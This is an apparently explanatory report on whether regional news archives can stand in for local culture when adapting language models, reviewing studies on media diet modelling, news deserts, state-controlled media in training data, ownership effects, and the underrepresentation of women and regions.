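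A researcher could test whether the news had changed people's views by giving free subscriptions to randomly chosen households and later comparing their views with those of households that got none. Chu and colleagues cite a review of media effects research in which the average correlation between exposure and outcomes was only 0.16, with 90 per cent of correlations between 0.07 and 0.32. They suggest that their own figures are higher because their method accounts for the content of the news. But their correlation of 0.458 between scores and the popularity of answers doesn't measure the effect of news on the people who see it, and a model could reach that figure even if the news had no effect.

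Selection does no harm to predictions about existing readers. It causes trouble when a developer applies the predictions to everyone else. Let *f* be the share of residents who follow the outlet, *a* the share of followers who hold an opinion, and *b* the share of other residents who hold it. If the model predicts the followers perfectly and the developer takes the result as the view of the whole province, the error is

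$$a - \big(f\,a + (1-f)\,b\big) = (1-f)(a-b)$$

If 36 per cent of residents follow the local paper, and 60 per cent of them oppose the reservoir compared with 45 per cent of other residents, a model that reflects only the followers' views will overestimate opposition at 60 per cent, when the true figure is about 50. If readership then halves and the gap between the two groups stays the same, the error grows from roughly 10 points to 12. The gap may well widen too, because the readers who stay are probably the ones the paper suits best.

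Many provinces have only one daily newspaper, which makes selection harder to study. Chu and colleagues could compare four audiences with different politics. With one newspaper, a developer can only compare readers with non-readers, and has no coverage that represents the non-readers.

### Opinions that change in weeks and customs that don't

The pandemic was close to ideal for this method because in January 2020 hardly anyone had a settled view of the virus, and most people learned about it only from the news. The weekly models for *The New York Times* predicted that about 45 per cent of its readers would call the virus a minor threat in late January, falling to about 25 per cent over the next few months. The surveys showed a similar fall.

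The models did worse where people already had firm opinions. In the economic study, they did better on concrete subjects such as incomes and the prices of goods than on government policy, where many people take their party's side. Chu and colleagues connect this with the political scientist John Zaller's theory that people accept or reject messages partly according to what they already believe, and answer a survey question from whatever accepted messages come to mind. News therefore has the most influence when it is the first to reach people on a subject they haven't thought about.

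Customs are at the opposite extreme. A fifty-year-old woman in the province may have been to forty funerals. She learned who should attend and what to bring by watching her family, and perhaps by making a mistake. A week of articles will not change what she learned, and she has no reason to consult them. Neither of Chu and colleagues' studies asked about customs like these. Their results support using news to predict what people think about a current event that they know mainly from the news, but the studies did not test long-standing values (see "Values and norms: what happens when models are trained on regional text").

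### Media diet modelling with newer models

A current model would probably predict opinion better than BERT, which dates from 2018. Replacing the n-gram model with BERT nearly doubled the correlation, and Chu and colleagues expected larger models to improve it further.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly with a current model, and doing so would be difficult. Chu and colleagues chose BERT because its original training text was Wikipedia and books, with no online news. A model released in 2026 has probably trained on articles from all four outlets and on published results of the surveys it would have to predict. A fair test would need news and surveys from after the model's training data ends.

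*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) cites the media diet paper but trains models on survey answers instead of news. The models' predictions were 32 to 46 per cent closer to real answers than those of the baseline methods. Training on survey answers makes sense for predicting surveys, but it is little help to a developer with 150 respondents.

A province also produces much less news. The daily in the earlier example prints about 350 articles a week on all subjects, which is fewer than the average national outlet in the study published on the coronavirus alone. Perhaps five of them would be about the reservoir, so the developer would have to pool months of coverage, and opinion might change during that time.

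Checking the predictions would also be difficult. If 36 per cent of the 150 survey respondents read the paper, that is 54 people, and a share estimated from 54 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. A model could be wrong by 10 points on every question and the error might not show up in the survey.

### Who follows local news

The best recent figures on exposure come from the United States, so they can only suggest what to check elsewhere. According to Pew Research Center's *Local News Fact Sheet* (2026), 21 per cent of American adults follow local news very closely, down from 37 per cent in 2016. That share is well below the level at which predictive value disappears in the COVID-19 regression. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked about different kinds of news, but it gives little reason to expect a local media diet model to match the national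 ones.

Attention to local news also varies between groups. Thirty-two per cent of people aged 65 and over follow it very closely, compared with 15 per cent of those under 30. The figure is 34 per cent for Black adults and 20 per cent for white adults. Supporters of the two main parties hardly differ. If a model trained on local news predicts opinions better for people who follow that news closely, it would be considerably more accurate for some groups than for others.

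Far more people get local news at least occasionally. The table gives the percentage of adults who told Pew Research Center that they often or sometimes get local news from each source.

| Source | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local television stations | 65 | 48 | 78 |
| Local radio stations | 52 | 36 | 54 |
| Online forums and neighbourhood groups | 52 | 54 | 40 |
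| Local daily newspaper | 36 | 29 | 42 |
| News influencers | 36 | 51 | 19 |
| Other community newspapers | 33 | 31 | 34 |

Daily newspapers reach as many people as influencers do, and just over half as many as television. For a developer who cares about exposure, transcripts of regional television news may be more useful than the newspaper archive, although television news has an older audience. Chatbot users are probably younger than regional news viewers, so the audience that a news archive represents may be quite different from the adapted model's users.

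Pew's 52 per cent for radio also relies on a generous measure, since it counts people who get news there "often or sometimes". Radio Ink's *Reuters*, an article on the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, describes a survey of more than 2,000 Americans in which local radio news reached only 10 per cent in a week, about the same as regional newspapers. Pew asked about kinds of source, however, while the Reuters Institute asked about particular news brands. A developer who reads that half of residents "get news from" an outlet should find out how often they do.

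*The Medill survey 2025* (Medill Local News Initiative, 2025) found that 18 per cent of people in the Chicago area got local news from newspapers every day, while 30 per cent got it from content creators, such as people posting on social media. Only 32 per cent of those under 30 followed local news daily, compared with 52 per cent of all residents.

The American Communities Project, which sorts US counties into types, found that 47 per cent of people say they learn more about their community from social media than from the news. In the ageing farm counties, 72 per cent agreed that they could be well informed about local matters without following the news. Developers might most want to use the local paper in place of scarce survey data in counties like these.

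The most common source of local news is friends, family and neighbours. In Pew's survey, 72 per cent of adults got local news from them at least sometimes, usually by word of mouth, which leaves no archive. This doesn't necessarily defeat the exposure premise, because newspapers can influence people who never read them. The neighbour may have read the paper, and an influencer may be talking about a story that a reporter broke. But each retelling drops some details and adds an opinion, and training a model on the original article doesn't capture those changes.

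Before training a model this way, the developer could ask a few hundred residents which outlets they used yesterday and how else they heard about the reservoir, then mix the training text in proportion to what people follow. Chu and colleagues' method of adding small sets of weights would allow something similar by combining models of single outlets into one that represents a mix of outlets.

### Regions without a local outlet

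Some places have no local outlet to follow. Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism tracks "news deserts", which *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (Medill Local News Initiative, 2026) describes as counties without any source of professional, locally based news. The United States had 238 such counties in 2026, 26 more than a year earlier. The 2025 edition estimated that 50 million Americans had limited or no access to local news, a figure that includes people with just one source (Fortune, 2025).

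Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that 170 newspapers closed in just over a year, leaving about 5,400, 40 per cent fewer than in 2004. New outlets have opened, including 75 in the past year, but too few to make up for the losses. Traffic to local newspaper websites has halved in recent years, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), so exposure to local papers is falling even where they survive.

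When local newspapers close, a regional archive can look complete but barely cover some counties. In southern Illinois, five neighbouring counties have almost no local journalism. The nearest regional paper, the *Southern Illinoisan*, has three news reporters for an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey together, and they rarely get to the more remote counties. A developer could accurately label the paper's text "southern Illinois", but a model trained on it would learn very little about those five counties.

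People in news deserts still form opinions, but from other material. MediaPost's *Starved For News* describes a Medill survey of people in these areas. Of those who follow the news daily, 51 per cent get it from sources other than journalists. Social media groups were the most common source, at 42 per cent, followed by television stations, presumably based elsewhere, at 41 per cent, friends and family at 33 per cent and influencers at 30 per cent. A media diet model for such a county would need posts from its Facebook groups, many of which are private, and would have to take local rumours as seriously as residents do.

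## When governments or owners decide what is printed

Even where a region still has a newspaper, its residents may have little say in what it prints. Suppose the governor's office controls the province's main daily, and every article about the reservoir calls it a gift to future generations. The archive would look as rich as any other, with dates, place names and good grammar, but a developer would learn very little from it about what residents think of the reservoir. The argument from news to culture therefore depends on the independence premise, that no government or distant owner fixes the content.

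*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates what happens to language models when the state controls the media and news is not a reliable stand-in for regional culture. Five of its six studies concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

### Government scripts in Chinese training text

China's central government sometimes orders newspapers to print articles it has written. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 such articles from party and commercial newspapers. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both sets "state-coordinated" media.

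They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of training text drawn from Common Crawl. Of its almost 190 million Chinese documents, about 3.1 million (1.64 per cent) shared long runs of words with state-coordinated articles, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. The comparison is uneven because the first figure includes matching passages on any site, while the second leaves out copies of Wikipedia text on other sites. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12.

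The overlap depended heavily on the subject. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate, but those that mentioned political leaders and institutions matched at rates between 3 and 24 per cent. So a newspaper under tight political control may still be a reasonable source for the local word for a bread roll or football results.

Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorised state-coordinated text. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of this text and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages, then gave each model the first half of every phrase. The models completed 3 to 10 per cent of the state-coordinated phrases almost exactly, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. This is good evidence that the models were trained on state-coordinated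 text, but neither the search nor the memorisation test can show that this text changed their answers.

### Training a model on scripted news

The team's continued-pretraining experiment is the closest to what our developer has in mind. It is also the only one of the six studies that directly tests whether controlled news changes a model's answers.

The researchers used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted articles, one on unscripted articles that state-controlled newspapers published about the same subjects in the same years, and one on other Chinese web pages. They then trained every copy on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a copy trained only on the instructions.

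After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was the more favourable to the government almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also moved the answers in that direction, but less. Since the unscripted articles covered similar events, the difference probably comes from how the government wrote about those events. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news replied that China is a democracy.

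The daily in our example prints 6,400 articles in about four months, so ten years of a controlled newspaper would be more than enough to produce an effect of this kind. The experiment may exaggerate the size of the effect, though, because the model had previously been trained on relatively little Chinese and was trained on these articles near the end, when new text tends to have the most influence. The 80 per cent figure also measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, so many of the changes could be small.

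Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese. A developer who adapts one model for several neighbouring regions could therefore introduce one government's opinions into answers in another region's language.

### Asking the same question in two languages

If controlled news has influenced commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers to hide the original language, and asked nine research assistants to pick the more favourable one. For questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8 per cent, which is no different from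 guessing.

Four commercial models showed the same pattern with another language model as the judge, and the pattern was stronger in the larger models. It also appeared with questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These experiments show that changing the language of the question changes the answer, but not why. Ordinary patriotic writing in Chinese could have the same effect as scripted news, and so could differences in how carefully companies train their models in each language.

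To compare countries, the researchers chose 37 that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in that language and in English. Where the media were less free, answers in the national language tended to favour the government more than answers in English did. In the freest countries, the answers differed little, or those in English favoured the government slightly more.

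This is a correlation, and countries with a free press also differ from others in many other ways. People in a country with a controlled press may also censor themselves online, or may actually like their government. The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China instead of the country itself, so answers in these languages aren't simply more favorable to every government. It also persisted when they compared these languages with Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

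Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best fits all six. Their argument seems right, since the training experiment shows that controlled news can shift a model's answers, and the audits find the differences one would expect if it had. But how much of those differences comes from controlled news is unknown, because only the companies could retrain the models without it.

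Our developer's more immediate problem is that the model may favour the national government even before it is trained on provincial newspapers. Asking it fifty political questions in both languages before this training would give the developer answers to compare with the adapted model's.

### Results for newer models

The models in the published audits had mostly been retired by the time the paper appeared in May 2026, so the team repeated several of the studies on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how far answers in the national language favoured the government. The correlation covers 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

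The new audits leave out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. According to the team's *Cross-National Audit*, this removed 2.5 per cent of questions for GPT-5.5 but 33.6 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's results therefore cover only the questions it answered.

The newer models completed far more of the state-coordinated phrases than the older ones, but some of the increase may come from changes in the test. *Memorization Evidence*, another page by the team, explains that the newer models were instructed to continue the text without comment. They could also write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and a match anywhere in the reply counted. The comparison between state-coordinated and ordinary phrases is more reliable because both were tested the same way. Messing reports that models still complete the state-coordinated phrases at least as often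 as the ordinary ones.

The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro also show that comparing languages can miss a bias present in both. The judges preferred its Chinese answers about China to its English ones in only 59 per cent of cases. *Model Audit* explains that the English answers were strongly favourable too, describing the political system as "whole-process people's democracy". A developer who sees a small gap between languages should read some of the answers before concluding that a model is balanced.

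### How much of the web comes from state media

China is an unusual case, with a huge population and a highly organised system of media control. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence beyond China with WorldStateMedia, a collection of 118 million pages from state media in 136 countries and 114 languages. The pages come from FineWeb, a public archive of web pages for training language models, so they show what a model might read.

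State media include both public broadcasters such as the BBC, whose journalists make their own editorial decisions, and state-controlled outlets, where a government sets or can override the editorial line. Li and colleagues took their labels from State Media Monitor, which grades outlets on funding, ownership and editorial control. Among English-language state media pages, the share from state-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025.

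State media of every kind made up only 0.36 per cent of English pages in 2013 and 0.19 per cent in 2025, which suggests that government propaganda is not widespread on the English-language web.

| Share of all English pages in the archive | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | about 0.14% | about 0.18% |
| Independent public media | about 0.22% | about 0.01% |

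Controlled outlets' share of English pages peaked at almost 0.4 per cent in early 2017. By 2025 it was less than half of that, though still slightly higher than in 2013. The independent broadcasters' share fell almost to zero. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after mid-2024 mainly to publishers blocking web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically).

The result also depends on which year's grades are used. The researchers applied the 2025 grades to every earlier year, and in 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US government's international broadcasters, including Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 grades, the controlled share still rises sharply, from 33 to 82 per cent.

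In some smaller languages, state media supply a substantial part of everything on the web.

| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Controlled outlets as a share of those |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Hungarian | 3.1% | 99.8% |
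| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high share of state media is not a bad sign in itself, because without public broadcasters a model would have much less Scottish Gaelic to learn from. A developer also can't tell from the label which state is involved. A Uyghur page from a controlled outlet could come from Chinese state media or from Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds and which State Media Monitor now also grades as controlled. The two would describe life in Xinjiang very differently.

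The low figure for Chinese is compatible with Waight and colleagues' finding of state-coordinated wording in 1.64 per cent of Chinese documents. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, whereas Waight and colleagues counted copied text anywhere. Only 12 per cent of the matches Waight and colleagues found came from known government or news sites, or about 0.2 per cent of all the documents. A developer who excluded every such site would therefore miss most of the copies.

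Some state media also write mainly for foreigners, so the place premise fails for their articles as well. Li and colleagues compared controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine, using a sample with 215,984 English articles from the Russian outlets and 4,066 from the Ukrainian ones. The Russian outlets' English articles covered subjects from around the world, such as the Libyan civil war, and described Crimea as having "rejoined" Russia. The outlets' articles in Russian and Ukrainian covered much more similar subjects, including government and the economy. The English articles would be the wrong choice for a developer who wants to know what Russians read about Russia, even though they are more plentiful.

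### The effect of publishers blocking crawlers

A website can tell crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0 per cent of reputable news sites turned away at least one AI company's crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23 per cent in September 2023, according to The Living Library's summary of the paper. Misinformation sites differ from state media, but the publishers of both want as many readers as possible and seldom depend on subscriptions.

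Publishers have good reasons to block crawlers, since AI companies have often used their work without paying. But blocking means that models built from open web data are trained on less and less of the journalism that is most likely to be independent. A developer can avoid this by licensing an archive directly from a publisher, but the base model has still learned from whatever the crawlers could reach.

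The Washington think tank FDD (2026) argues that paywalls and blocking also lead chatbots that search the web to send users to state media. This is plausible, but a comparison with these outlets' existing readership only partly supports it.

In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher (2026) identified the owners of 9,761 news sites, measured how concentrated ownership was in 77 countries, and compared the sites' traffic with how often AI systems cited them. When the questions were mostly in English, none of five systems cited state-controlled outlets significantly more than their traffic would predict. When questions were in a country's own language, 16.7 per cent of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0 per cent when the questions were in English.

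Russia and China account for most of that difference. The local-language data are also thin, with 2,961 citations from 16 countries in a related test. When Carragher compared citations with traffic country by country, state-controlled media did better in seven of ten countries, which could easily happen by chance. In the related test, state-controlled outlets received about as many citations as their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets of similar size received only 0.61 times as many. If this result holds up, chatbots under-cite commercial news more than they over-cite state news. Blocking would be an obvious explanation, but Carragher did not test it.

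### Retrieving articles from one side of a dispute

Li and colleagues tested how state media articles retrieved by a search system affect a model's answers. They asked four models, in the languages of the countries concerned, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The models answered with no documents, with Wikipedia articles or with state media articles.

Answers differed most between languages when the system retrieved articles only from the country whose language the question used, for example, only from Russian outlets when the question was in Russian. The effect was strongest when the articles were in English. Retrieving articles from all the countries in a dispute made the answers more consistent, but it also moved them furthest from Wikipedia, which served as the answer key.

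The accuracy results are hard to interpret because Wikipedia was the answer key. Wikipedia articles would have had an advantage even if the state media articles had been perfectly accurate. Retrieving Wikipedia articles improved the score in seven of eight settings, while retrieving state media articles lowered it in eight of sixteen and raised it in two. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and newer models may handle conflicting sources better.

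The finding about one-sided retrieval matters more to our developer. If the province and its neighbour both claim the river that feeds the reservoir, a system that searches only the province's newspapers will probably repeat the province's claim. Adding the neighbour's newspapers would at least give the model both claims, and it could then tell the user which side makes each one.

### Private owners

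A company can also decide what local journalists report. Five companies controlled 37 per cent of local television stations in the United States in 2016, according to *Media Consolidation Means Less Local News, More Right Wing Slant* (Andrews, 2019). The article describes a study of the largest, Sinclair Broadcast Group, by the political scientists Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain.

In September 2017 Sinclair bought a group of stations, ten of which produced their own news. Martin and McCrain compared their transcripts from before and after the purchase with those of rival stations in the same places. Anything that affected a whole city, such as a hurricane or an election, should have changed the rivals' coverage too, so this comparison gives much better evidence of cause than noting that Sinclair's stations differ from others.

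After the purchase, the share of airtime given to national politics rose by about three percentage points relative to rival stations, roughly a quarter of the average share. The share given to local politics fell by about one and a half points. The language of the political coverage also moved to the right, by about as much as the typical difference between stations.

Sinclair's new stations did not gain viewers, and may have lost a few, which suggests that the company was not adjusting the news to local tastes. Cost is a more likely reason for the change, because a company can show one segment about Washington on all its stations, while a report on the county council is useful in only one place. Sinclair's stations also increased their coverage of scandals around President Trump, which fits this explanation because a purely partisan owner might have avoided them.

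Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder reached a different conclusion about political slant. They found that stations Sinclair bought covered party politics less and showed no clear conservative shift (University of Colorado Boulder, 2021). Martin and McCrain measured slant only in segments that were mostly about national politics. Changes in those segments could be hard to see in the Colorado analysis, which covered 350,000 stories of all kinds. Both groups agree that local news suffered. In the Colorado study, it continued to shrink at five of six stations, while stories from other cities took up more space.

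Gentzkow and Shapiro found that owners made almost no difference to the slant of American newspapers in 2005, so the effect of a sale probably depends on the owner and on how much the owner can save. If the province's daily changed hands in 2021, our developer can easily check whether the later issues are still local enough to use by counting how many articles name a place in the province in the years before and after the sale.

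The number of owners in a country is a less useful guide. Carragher uses a standard index of concentration that adds up the squares of the owners' percentage market shares, so the maximum, for a single owner, is 10,000. Across 55 countries, journalists reported more pressure from owners where the largest owner was bigger, but the correlation was only 0.36. The United Kingdom scores 1,877, mainly because the BBC attracts 40 per cent of the traffic. Türkiye scores only 1,360, although its press is much less free. A region can have a dozen newspapers with different owners who all avoid criticising the same governor.

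### Filtering out controlled media

One remedy is to remove controlled media before training. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, did this for the Latvian company Tilde's model, which covers 34 European languages. They first blocked websites that spread Russian propaganda, using lists of domains that authorities such as Latvia's media regulator have restricted.

They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in what was left, as one would expect if most copies of official text are on other sites. So they used a statistical method to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by subject, and deleted the groups whose typical words concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. The content filtering removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

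Deleting whole subjects removes far more than propaganda, though it is easy to see why a Latvian company would want to do it. Government scripts share many words with an exiled Russian journalist's report on the war, and with a gay teenager's blog about growing up in a Russian-speaking family in Riga. A model trained on the remaining text has less to draw on when Russian speakers ask about these subjects, and may fall back on what it learned in other languages.

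Filtering also requires somebody to decide which views count as propaganda and which belong to the region. Bergmanis and colleagues describe the content they removed as strongly anti-Western and pro-Russian. Some Russian speakers in the Baltic countries hold such views without any instruction from Moscow, so a developer who wanted to represent them would lose part of the evidence by removing this content. Leaving everything in is also a choice, because it gives the most influence to whoever publishes the most.

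It is hard to say whether the filter worked, because the tests of the base model covered grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, none of which would reveal a change in its political answers. Waight and colleagues' method could help test this. A developer could train one copy of a model with the disputed text and one without it, then ask people from the region to compare the answers without knowing which copy produced them.

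A milder approach is to keep the text but label each article at the top with its outlet and who controls that outlet, much as Mukherjee and colleagues did with countries. The model could then learn that certain phrases are typical of the governor's newspaper. Nobody seems to have tested this with state media, and labelling the original article would leave copies elsewhere unlabelled.

### Official language as part of a culture

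Somebody from a country with a controlled press might object to treating official language as contamination. People there have heard it at school, at work and on television all their lives. They recognise the slogans, joke about them and know when it is wise to repeat them. If culture includes the knowledge people share and use to understand one another, official language is surely part of it.

There is some evidence for this in how people use chatbots. Waight and colleagues examined a sample of political requests that Chinese-speaking users had sent to ChatGPT, and half were for a piece of writing for school or work, such as an essay on Chinese politics. A student with that assignment needs the official phrases, and a model that did not know them would be of little help.

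Official text is also correct about many things. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health authorities influence models in much the same way as state media do. A parent who asks when a baby's next vaccination is due presumably wants the national schedule.

So the objection holds for language use and for much factual knowledge. It is much weaker for opinions and values, because people can know a slogan without believing it. Most of the matching documents in CulturaX came from outside known government and news sites, but that doesn't settle whether the people who posted them believed what they said. An official phrase on a school's website might reflect how the teachers think, or the head teacher might have had to post it.

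Some people come to believe what controlled media tell them, and a newspaper could then predict their opinions because it helped shape them. A developer would need independent evidence of those opinions, and even a survey may not provide it. A resident who is afraid to criticise the governor in print may be equally careful with an interviewer. If so, a model trained on the governor's newspaper could match the survey closely while both misrepresented what people privately think.

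The developer's sensible aim is a model that can explain the official position on the reservoir and attribute it correctly, without presenting it as what residents believe. This is easier with retrieval than with training, because each retrieved article comes with its source. Neither method can supply what the newspaper left out, so if the governor's office kept the families who lost their land out of the paper for ten years, the developer will have to ask them directly.

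## Dominant voices and stereotypes

News can leave people out even when no governor or distant owner interferes, because reporters have little time and some residents are much easier to reach than others. The representation premise then fails, and a model trained on the news learns mostly about the people reporters talk to. The model can worsen the imbalance by giving a single answer to questions on which residents differ.

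### Women in the news

The widest evidence on how often different groups are heard in the news concerns women. Every five years, the Global Media Monitoring Project examines one day's news around the world. Teams in each country apply the same coding scheme to newspapers, radio and television newscasts, and news websites (GMMP, 2025). *Who Makes the News?* (2025), from WACC, the Christian communication association that runs the project, covers 30,049 articles from 94 countries on 6 May 2025 and the 58,563 people in them.

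Women made up 26 per cent of news subjects and sources, according to UN Women's *Half the world only a quarter of the news* (2025). That is nine points more than 30 years ago, but the figure has barely changed in the last 15. If the province's papers resemble this average, our developer can't avoid the imbalance by using only recent articles, because it was about as large when the ten-year archive began.

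The voice error is men's excess share of voice (74 minus 50, or 24 points) multiplied by the gap in opinion between men and women. If support for the reservoir is 10 points higher among men, the news overstates it by only 2.4 points. If men and women are 40 points apart on who should look after elderly parents, the error is 9.6 points.

Unequal voice can also affect which subjects the news covers. Noël James of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that fewer than 2% of stories dealt with gender-based violence, and that stories challenging gender stereotypes were at a 30-year low. A developer can give more weight to the women a newspaper quotes, but reweighting cannot add missing stories.

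A single day is a weak basis for judging any one country, since the average country contributed only about 320 articles. In Pakistan, for example, women were 13 per cent of the people in the news, down from 18 per cent in 2020, according to Pakistan Press Foundation's *Women Reporters’ Share in Pakistan’s Media Falls to 4%, Reports GMMP 2025*. But military tensions with India dominated the news on the monitoring day. A developer counting voices in a provincial paper should choose about a dozen issues spread over a year.

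### Reporters, officials and suspects

Reporters can be even less representative than the people in the news. Women were 4 per cent of the reporters in Pakistan's sample, and the monitors found no women reporting in television, radio or online news that day.

It is less clear how much a reporter's background changes the text. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that American newspapers' Washington bureaus followed the politics of their papers' home readers, so for political slant the audience may matter more than the writer. Background probably matters more in coverage of customs. A reporter from the majority who attends a minority wedding will describe whatever differs from weddings at home, while a reporter from the minority might not think to mention those details. A model trained on the first reporter's article may learn to describe the minority's weddings as colourful and strange.

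Caste could have the same effect within an Indian town, as could race within an American one. If most of a newspaper's editors come from a few castes, the weddings its features present as typical may be typical only of those castes. Before paying for the archive, the developer can ask the publisher about the makeup of its newsroom.

Local news also quotes some groups more than others because reporters rely on official sources. A reporter with an hour to write about a reservoir will probably call the water authority before local farmers, because the authority has a press officer and the farmers don't. The authority's statement is also easy to quote safely. Even if reporters have no bias against farmers, after ten years the news archive may contain the authority's arguments in its own words and the farmers' arguments mainly in summary.

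Crime stories deserve particular care because the police may be their only source. One check is to compare the suspects in a newspaper's crime stories with those in arrest records. Arrests also depend on whom the police choose to stop, so they are not a neutral record of who commits crime, but the comparison does show whether the newspaper adds its own distortion.

A model can learn a false association even from a newspaper that passes this check. Suppose a minority accounts for 20 per cent of arrests and the province's daily reports 200 arrests in exact proportion, so 40 suspects belong to the minority and 160 to the majority. The daily mentions ethnicity for 30 of the 40 but for only 10 of the 160, because editors treat the majority as the default. The minority therefore makes up 75 per cent of the suspects whose ethnicity is mentioned. A model learns from the words on the page, so it may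 connect the minority with crime far more strongly than the arrests justify. The developer should count how often the paper mentions each group's ethnicity, as well as how often each group appears.

### Which region counts as "Indian"

Some regions also dominate others. *Common to Whom?*, published in January 2026, tested how far Indians in different regions share everyday practices, and which regions' practices language models treat as the norm. The researchers asked five people in each of five regions 611 questions about topics such as food, clothing, festivals and transport. They counted an answer as a region's answer if at least four of its five participants agreed on it.

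All five regions had an answer to 132 of the questions, and the five answers matched for 52 of these, or 39.4 per cent. The regions differed, for example, on the usual gift for new parents, which was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, and clothes in the East and West. The matching was strict, since "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers. Five people are too few to represent a region of many millions, and the researchers recruited them online, which may have favoured English speakers.

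People within a region often disagreed too. Participants in the East agreed on only 276 of the 611 questions (45 per cent), and those in the West, who agreed most often, agreed on 354 (58 per cent). Adapting a model to a region instead of a country therefore solves only part of the problem.

To find out which practices models treat as Indian, the researchers took 79 questions with at least three different regional answers. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose among the answers, but didn't tell them which region each came from. A model with no preference would choose each region's answer about 20 per cent of the time.

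| Region | Share of choices, lowest to highest among the eight models |
|---|---|
| Central | 24.7–28.8% |
| North | 22.4–26.1% |
| South | 16.6–19.9% |
| East | 13.3–18.9% |
| West | 12.9–17.7% |

*Common to Whom?* suggests three reasons for this preference. Hindi, the main language of the North and Centre, has 10 to 100 times as much web text as languages such as Assamese, Odia and Kannada. Models also split words in less common languages into more fragments, which makes those languages harder to learn. And Hindi-language media and Bollywood films dominate portrayals of India at home and abroad. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them, so it can't show how much of the preference comes from news or other media.

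The 20 per cent benchmark also weights the regions equally, regardless of population. A model that favoured regions in proportion to their population would fail this test too, but it would still give many users in the East the wrong answer if they did not say where they lived.

Naming the region in the question did not fully solve the problem. Only 13 to 21 per cent of answers were then completely correct, although most of the others were partly correct. The researchers examined 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that 89 fell short because they added too much. For example, when asked which colours people avoid in West India, models correctly answered black on auspicious holidays, but added general material about mourning and days of the week. A reader from elsewhere could not tell which part was specific to the region.

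### Paris and the other French regions

*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested models' factual knowledge of France's 13 metropolitan regions with 3,132 multiple-choice questions based on institutional documents. The results below are averages of the published scores for the 32 downloadable models tested.

| Subject of the questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| France as a whole | 68% |
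| Île-de-France (Paris and its surroundings) | 64% |
| Corsica | 60% |
| Centre-Val de Loire | 52% |

The models' knowledge was strongest for the capital region and weakest for neighbouring Centre-Val de Loire, so being close to the capital evidently doesn't help. Corsica came second despite having very few inhabitants, perhaps because people write a lot about an island with a strong identity of its own. A region that outsiders find unremarkable may be at a greater disadvantage than a small but distinctive one.

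The mix of subjects may explain part of the gap. Demography, one of the hardest subjects, made up 15 per cent of the questions about Centre-Val de Loire and 5 per cent of those about Île-de-France. But a larger share of the Île-de-France questions covered history, which was also hard.

A separate set of 220 questions covered regional vocabulary and usage. Models trained mainly on French had no systematic advantage over general multilingual models of the same size. The largest French-specific model, Luciole-23B, answered 77.3 per cent correctly, while Mistral-Nemo, a multilingual model half its size, answered 78.6 per cent. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues suggest that regional French is as scarce in French training collections as in multilingual ones. If so, adding a national French-language newspaper to the training text would do little to teach a model the province's word for a bread roll.

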